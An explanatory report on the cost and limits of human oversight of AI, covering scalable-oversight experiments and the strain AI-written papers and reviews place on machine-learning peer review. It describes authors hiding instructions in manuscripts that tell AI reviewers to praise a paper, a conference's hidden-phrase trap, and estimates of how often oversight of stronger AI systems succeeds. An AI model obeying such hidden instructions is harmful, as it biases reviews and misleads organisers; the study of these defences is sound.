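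Triage saves reviewers little time when nearly every case is difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), an AI guard decided which of 125 actions by agents needed human approval. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by raising a false alarm on almost every safe one. Because a missed danger was worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to send nearly everything to a person. The reviewers were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how human reviewers would behave, but it does show the limits of the guard. Frontier benchmarks also consist mostly of difficult cases, because their makers remove the easy ones.

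### Splitting a question among specialists

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several can each rule something out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

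Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives the correct answer. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, chosen at random from the *K* − 1 wrong ones. If the model is wrong, it has a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of having picked the ruled-out answer. Let *q* be the share of the "no" questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out answer. Then:

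estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 percent.

A label that only rules out one wrong answer carries less information than one that gives the correct answer, so the evaluator needs more of them. For questions with *K* answer choices and a model with true accuracy *A*, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* of these labels to match the precision of one ordinary label.

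| Options | Model's accuracy | "No" labels to match one ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 6 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.5 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 |
| 16 | 80% | 18.5 |

When a question has four options and the model is right 80 percent of the time, ruling out a field saves money only if it costs less than 29 percent as much as a full answer. Unusually, the method gets cheaper as models improve. Its main advantage is that it can work when nobody can supply a full answer.

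The method also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If specialists wrongly ruled out their own field in one of every ten cases where the answer belonged to it, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent on four-option questions would appear to score about 73 percent on the "no" labels. Yin and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happens because they generated the labels from existing answer keys instead of asking specialists. Their formula worked well on large question sets, but on a small set of financial reports covering 16 industries, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The method also requires multiple-choice questions, which rules out most of the open-ended work that is expensive to grade.

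### Reviewers who defer to the tool

A person who always accepts the tool's verdict adds cost without adding judgment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation can lead people to do this. Jain and colleagues measured this effect by giving separate groups of raters nine versions of the same assistant. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved from 69.3 to 73.3 percent on the doubtful sentences. They did better when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong.

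When raters were also shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy on sentences the AI had judged correctly rose to 86 percent, compared with 71 percent for unaided raters. But on sentences the AI had misjudged, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them.

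Experts may benefit less than these raters did. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the verdict with the reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Specialists are more like the practised raters than the beginners, so a tool tested on beginners needs to be tested again on specialists.

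*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few tests with practising experts. A Google system called g-AMIE interviews a patient by text without giving medical advice. It then writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor with at least five years' experience reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

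The researchers ran 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. The final decisions were better when g-AMIE had done the interview than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced doctors had done it under the same restrictions. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took less time than full consultations in earlier work, but those consultations were not part of the randomised trial, so the time saving is less certain than the difference in quality. Vedadi and colleagues say the unfamiliar way of working probably made the human clinicians look worse than they are.

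One of g-AMIE's case notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than mistaken statements, because the reviewer has to already know what the note should include. Reading the whole transcript makes omissions easier to find, but takes up some of the time the note was meant to save.

Supervision may become harder as models pull further ahead of the people checking them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play both overseer and overseen in four games. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap, allowing for a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimates were 51.7 percent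 for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10 percent for finding malicious code and 9.4 percent for containing an AI in a simulated company. They were lower when the overseen system was stronger.

No people took part, so these percentages don't apply directly to human reviewers. But an expert's ability changes little from year to year, so tools will have to make up for a wider gap as models improve. Debate looks the most promising of the four because stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters did not.

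| Experiment | Who gave the verdicts | What the main comparison measured |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Programming contractors | Accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts | Accuracy |
| Jain and colleagues | Non-experts | Accuracy |
| Vedadi and colleagues | Practising doctors | Quality, and time compared with earlier work |
| Yin and colleagues | Nobody (simulated labels) | Accuracy |

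None of these experiments measures its main result in money, so anyone budgeting for expert reviewers has to assume a speed-up and then ask how long it would last.

### How long a faster reviewer helps

A tool that speeds up reviewers by a fixed factor lowers the cost of each judgment, but the cost still grows at the same rate. Suppose a judgment takes two hours and costs $100 at $50 an hour. A new tool doubles the reviewer's speed, and the cost falls to $50. If the hours needed without the tool double every four months, the cost with the tool is back to $100 after four months and reaches $400 after a year, compared with $800 without it.

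If the review hours needed without the tool double every *D* months and the tool makes reviewers *S* times as fast, the cost returns to its level before the tool after *D* × log₂(*S*) months.

| Hours double every | Twofold speed-up lasts | Fourfold | Tenfold | Cost after a year with a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 4 times the original |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months | 1.6 times |
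| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months | Same as the original |

With a four-month doubling time, the tool would have to make reviewers four times as fast after four months and 16 times as fast after a year to keep the cost at $50. A tool built on frontier models might improve at that rate for a while, but the experiments so far give no reason to expect it to.

A four-month doubling time suits human baselines, which lengthen with METR's time horizon. AI assistance can't shorten a baseline attempt, because the attempt measures how long a person takes without it. Grading time may grow more slowly, so the slower rows of the table are probably more realistic for grading. First Proof's referee time per solution did not rise between June and October, though the meetings had a fixed length.

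Machine checking can give experts more than a one-time saving if it takes over the part of their work that is growing. Suppose a referee spends five hours checking a proof's logic and five hours judging whether the result matters. Having a program check the logic halves the referee's time. If both parts doubled every four months, the referee would be back to ten hours after four months. But if only the logic grew at that rate, a referee without the program would need 45 hours after a year, while one with the program would still need five. Evaluators can't get this saving in fields such as law.

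Building benchmarks involves a similar mix of work. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski hesitantly guessed at a twofold speed-up. If that guess is right, the gain disappears once models can solve 75 percent of the sound drafts instead of 50 percent, because a writer then needs twice as many drafts for each question that the models fail.

The maximum speedup is lower in mathematics if, as Burnham says, ideas are still the bottleneck. If finding the idea takes a third of the time and tools double the speed of everything else, the whole job goes only 1.5 times as fast, which would offset about ten weeks of growth at the four-month rate. Even if the tools did everything else instantly, the job would go only three times as fast, which would offset just over six months of growth.

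## Scientific peer review and AI-written papers

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, specialists in the subject read it and judge whether it is correct, original and worth publishing. They usually do this without pay, in time left over from their own research.

AI has reduced the work of producing a paper much more than the work of judging one. A model can draft the text, write the code and run simple experiments in days, while a reviewer still needs hours to work out whether the method supports the conclusion. In 2026 NeurIPS banned AI-written submissions from its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. NeurIPS (2026) explained that authors who submit AI-generated text shift the work of verifying it onto reviewers.

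### The load on each reviewer

The average number of reviews that each person has to write is:

reviews per reviewer = papers × reviews per paper ÷ active reviewers

The three leading machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, or about 3.9 reviews per paper and 4.2 per reviewer. Reviewers averaged more reviews at ICML, where Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, count 90,822 reviews by 17,310 reviewers in the main track, or about 5.2 each.

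Assuming a careful review takes four hours, ICLR's reviewers each spent about 17 hours reviewing, or about 305,000 hours in total. That is 120 times the human labour behind METR's 2025 time-horizon paper. At $50 an hour, the reviewing would have cost $15.2 million, or $780 per submission.

The reviewing load depends on why submissions are growing. New researchers submit papers, but they can also review. If papers and reviewers both double, the load at ICLR stays at 4.2, but if AI lets the same people write twice as many papers, the load rises to 8.4.

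| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | Not given | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 |
| ICML 2023 | 6,538 | Not given | – |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | Not given | – |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1.38 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.08 |
| FAccT 2026 | 985 | 640 | 1.54 |

The ICML figure for 2025 comes from an encyclopedia entry, *International Conference on Machine Learning*. FAccT (2026), a smaller conference on the social effects of computing, had 21 percent more submissions than the year before.

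Recruiting new reviewers can limit the number of papers per reviewer without maintaining the quality of reviews. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) warns that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people handle papers. NeurIPS also had to draw more of its area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, from people who had nominated themselves. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions.

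Experienced reviewers often decline invitations. In 2026, NeurIPS invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, to judge workshop proposals. It recruited 353 of them, about a third (NeurIPS, 2026).

### How much of the growth comes from AI

Submissions to NeurIPS grew by about 18 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, and much of that growth came before AI could write a passable paper. Submissions to ICML grew by 36 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 and then doubled in one year, which looks more like an effect of AI.

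Figures from arXiv, the main public archive for papers not yet peer reviewed, make that explanation less certain. The economics blogger paulgp found that the number of machine-learning papers there grew by 18 percent a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. If ICML submissions had grown at that rate after 2025, the 2026 conference would have received about 14,300 papers, roughly 10,400 fewer than it did. Researchers must have sent ICML a larger share of what they wrote or sent it many papers that they never posted on arXiv, and AI could have contributed to either.

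Resubmission probably accounts for part of the increase. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,408 papers and authors withdrew another 5,042, and they could resubmit many of these to the next conference. If a paper has a 27 percent chance of acceptance each time and its authors resubmit it until it is accepted, it goes through an average of 3.7 rounds and about 14 reviews. A weak paper that AI produced in a week can therefore take reviewers far more time than it took its authors.

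Evidence that AI is writing more of the text is stronger. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that language models had modified up to 22 percent of computer science papers and up to 9 percent of mathematics papers by September 2024. NeurIPS later ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on about 1,000 submissions to its datasets track from each of 2025 and 2026. Pangram flagged at least half the text in 5.6 percent of the 2025 submissions and 43.7 percent of the 2026 submissions.

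Epoch AI found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Those papers matter most for reviewing because referees have to check mathematics the authors may not have worked out themselves. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge language models.

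Acknowledgments can rise because more people use AI or because more people admit it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a Peking University study of 75,000 papers, in which only about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using AI writing tools disclosed it. Mathematicians must now disclose AI use more often than that, because at that rate only 2.5 percent of papers would acknowledge AI even if all of them used it. The April figure may have missed many users, in which case actual use rose less than sixfold.

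### Papers written by AI

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, tested whether a fully AI-written paper could pass review. In 2025 it sent three papers by its AI Scientist system to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' agreement. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The company later found citation mistakes in the papers, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do, and three submissions are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Kirgis and colleagues gave two AI-written papers to researchers who already knew the answers, and the researchers rejected both.

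Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required each paper's main author to be an AI system and used both AI and human reviewers. It accepted 48 of about 250 complete submissions. The organisers set it up to study AI authorship, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence of how such papers would do elsewhere.

Reviewers at ordinary conferences miss some errors that need no expertise to find. The detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. One citation listed the authors as John Doe and Jane Smith. At least three people had reviewed each paper. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it had a commercial reason to find fake citations, but anyone can check whether a cited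 paper exists.

Reviewers miss invented citations when they don't check the reference list. They also miss mistakes in the research itself, which are harder to find. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. At that rate, a panel of four would notice such a flaw about 5 percent of the time. Poor reviewing was therefore a problem before AI-written papers became common, and a higher load gives reviewers less time for each paper.

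Even the almost mechanical task of checking references took up senior researchers' time at ICLR 2026. The conference used software to extract references and look them up. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs and then the programme chairs checked the flagged papers by hand. ICLR rejected a paper only after at least three people had looked at it.

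NeurIPS banned AI-written position papers but allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing, which made the ban harder to enforce. Pangram, an AI-text detector, splits a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated text. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, it flagged every passage in 28 percent of submissions. A flagged passage that long may contain only a few AI-written sentences, so NeurIPS switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90 percent of their text flagged then fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent.

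The stricter method also missed more AI-written papers. NeurIPS tried it on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, and only seven reached the 90 percent mark. The ordinary method had flagged no papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as mostly AI-written. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, and requested drafts of another 123 to show that the ideas were the authors' own. At 3.9 reviews per paper and four hours per review, the 178 rejections would have saved about 2,800 hours of reviewing, but the organisers had to test the detector, set the thresholds and read the appeals.

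### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers have access to the same AI tools as authors, and many use them to keep up with their workload. Pangram estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI and that more than half showed some sign of AI use, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). That 21 percent would be about 16,000 reviews. A similar test on reviews from 2022 classified nearly all of them as human-written.

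ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. It did not punish reviewers merely for using AI, because a reviewer may have formed a sound judgment and asked a model to improve the wording. The chairs then had to decide whether the flagged reviews were any good, which added to their work.

ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial of two rules for reviewers' use of language models. The conservative rule banned it, while the permissive rule let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the conservative rule. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors did not, ICML moved a random tenth to the conservative rule and left the rest under the permissive one.

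The choice of rule made almost no difference to ICML's acceptance rate, which was 27.0 percent under the conservative rule and 26.5 percent under the permissive one. Reviews under the permissive rule were 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a five-point range. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, half of that advantage disappeared, so the chairs may have liked longer reviews.

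A second comparison, which randomised the reviewers, used 940 papers that had each received reviews under both rules. The average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6 (95 percent interval from −0.067 to 0.071).

The trial is good evidence about the effect of the rules but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because many reviewers ignored the rule they had agreed to. In a survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive rule admitted a use that it forbade. Pangram classified only 48 percent of reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent from the permissive group. If the rule changed how people wrote only 13 percent of reviews, the difference between those two figures, AI could have raised the scores in the affected reviews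 by about half a point without the trial detecting it. If the rule instead changed the behaviour of 69 percent of reviewers, the share implied by the survey, the trial could have missed an effect of at most about 0.1 points.

Kim and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers took. Reviewers who used AI generally said it saved time and improved their reviews, but the programmers in METR's study also believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

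Organisers have tried using AI openly in peer review. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system read reviewers' drafts and suggested improvements. Kim and colleagues report that 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and assessors who didn't know which were which found them more informative. The suggestions improved the reviews but gave reviewers a little more work, so they didn't reduce the load.

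AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system produced nearly 23,000 reviews in less than a day. People would have needed about 92,000 hours at four hours per review. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on some points, including technical accuracy. But authors are poor judges of whether criticism of their own work is fair. The AI reviews also gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers, so the pilot could not show whether a conference could manage with fewer human reviewers.

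### Hidden instructions

Some authors have hidden text in their manuscripts that instructs AI reviewers to write favourable reviews. Human readers don't see the text, but a model that processes the file may follow the instruction. A reviewer who relies entirely on a model therefore risks submitting a review biased by the author's hidden instruction.

At ICML 2026, the organisers used the same technique on reviewers, hiding instructions in each submission that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition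 of submitting their own work.

The trap flagged about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under the ban, while 22.5 percent of reviewers later admitted breaking the ban. It catches only people who upload the file and paste the answer back with little editing, and anyone who knows about it can avoid it. But false accusations are very unlikely, because the organisers designed the trap so that the chance of even one among all 53,000 reviews was about one in 10,000.

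Rejecting the 497 papers removed the need for up to 1,900 reviews, but some of those papers already had a full set. ICML also deleted the 795 reviews, so area chairs had to look for replacements. In addition, a person had to inspect every flagged case. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a post on the blog argmin, calls this a poor use of human labour. It predicts that reviewers will screen files for hidden text next year, and argues that rules that make the process more burdensome push people towards AI.

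NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some careful reviewers came across them. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover said he at first marked a paper for rejection because he thought its authors had planted the text, but changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second paper (The Scientist, *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy*, 2026). NeurIPS has told reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the paper, but others may have rejected papers without asking.

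### Who pays for the remedies

| Response | Who bears the cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on submissions | Prolific authors and newcomers | None yet |
| Submission fees | Authors, especially poorer ones | No figures |
| Duty to review | Authors | More reviewers, of uneven quality |
| Bans on AI-written text | Authors, and organisers who enforce them | 18.4 percent of NeurIPS position papers rejected |
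| arXiv suspensions | Careless authors, then other venues' reviewers | No figures |
| Paid refereeing | Funders | Works for a few dozen proofs |
| Required formal proofs | Authors | No figures |

For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited every author to 20 papers, and anyone who has never published at a major AI conference to one. The upper limit is generous, since 20 papers at 3.9 reviews each need 78 reviews, the full load of 18 to 19 reviewers. The one-paper limit should stop someone with no record from submitting a batch of AI-written papers, but it will also prevent a doctoral student from outside the field who has two good papers from submitting both.

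A submission fee would discourage bulk submission without capping the number of papers anyone can submit. On the earlier assumptions, the fee would have to be $780 per paper to cover the full cost of reviewing. A company laboratory could easily pay that, but many university groups could not. A $50 fee would be easier to defend and would still cost someone submitting 20 papers $1,000, but it would pay for only one of the roughly 16 hours reviewers spend on each paper.

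ICML and NeurIPS instead require some authors to review. This ties the supply of reviewers to the number of submissions, though reviewers whose own papers are at stake may do the minimum. Both conferences can reject the papers of reviewers who neglect their duties, and NeurIPS did so in 11 cases of gross negligence in 2025. ICML also gives the top quarter of its reviewers free registration.

A less labor-intensive idea from ICML is to ask authors who submit several papers to rank them. Area chairs then look more closely at papers where the authors' rankings and the reviewers' scores disagree strongly. Authors know their own work and can rank it in minutes, so this directs scarce attention without requiring more of it. It can't help with authors who submit only one paper or who haven't read their own AI-written papers.

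arXiv has no referees to relieve, but its moderators face the same flood. According to the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, arXiv will suspend authors for a year if a paper contains indisputable evidence that they didn't check what a model wrote. After that, a reputable journal or conference has to accept their papers before arXiv will post them. The suspension costs honest authors nothing. The second condition, however, sends the work of checking suspect authors back to volunteer reviewers.

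Conferences could also pay their reviewers, as First Proof does. At its June rate of up to $615 per solution, reviewing ICLR's 19,525 submissions would cost up to about $12 million. The three large machine-learning conferences could perhaps raise this much from the AI companies that recruit there. But ICLR needs 18,000 reviewers, compared with the 30 referees who met for First Proof, and paying existing reviewers would not by itself add more.

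Mathematics journals could also ask for a Lean proof with each submission. That would shift the work of checking the logic from referees to authors, but a strict requirement would exclude good papers in areas that Lean's library doesn't yet cover well. Lean proofs would also do little for machine-learning conferences, where most papers claim that a method worked in an experiment. Checking that claim means rerunning the experiment or finding someone who can tell from the description whether it went wrong.
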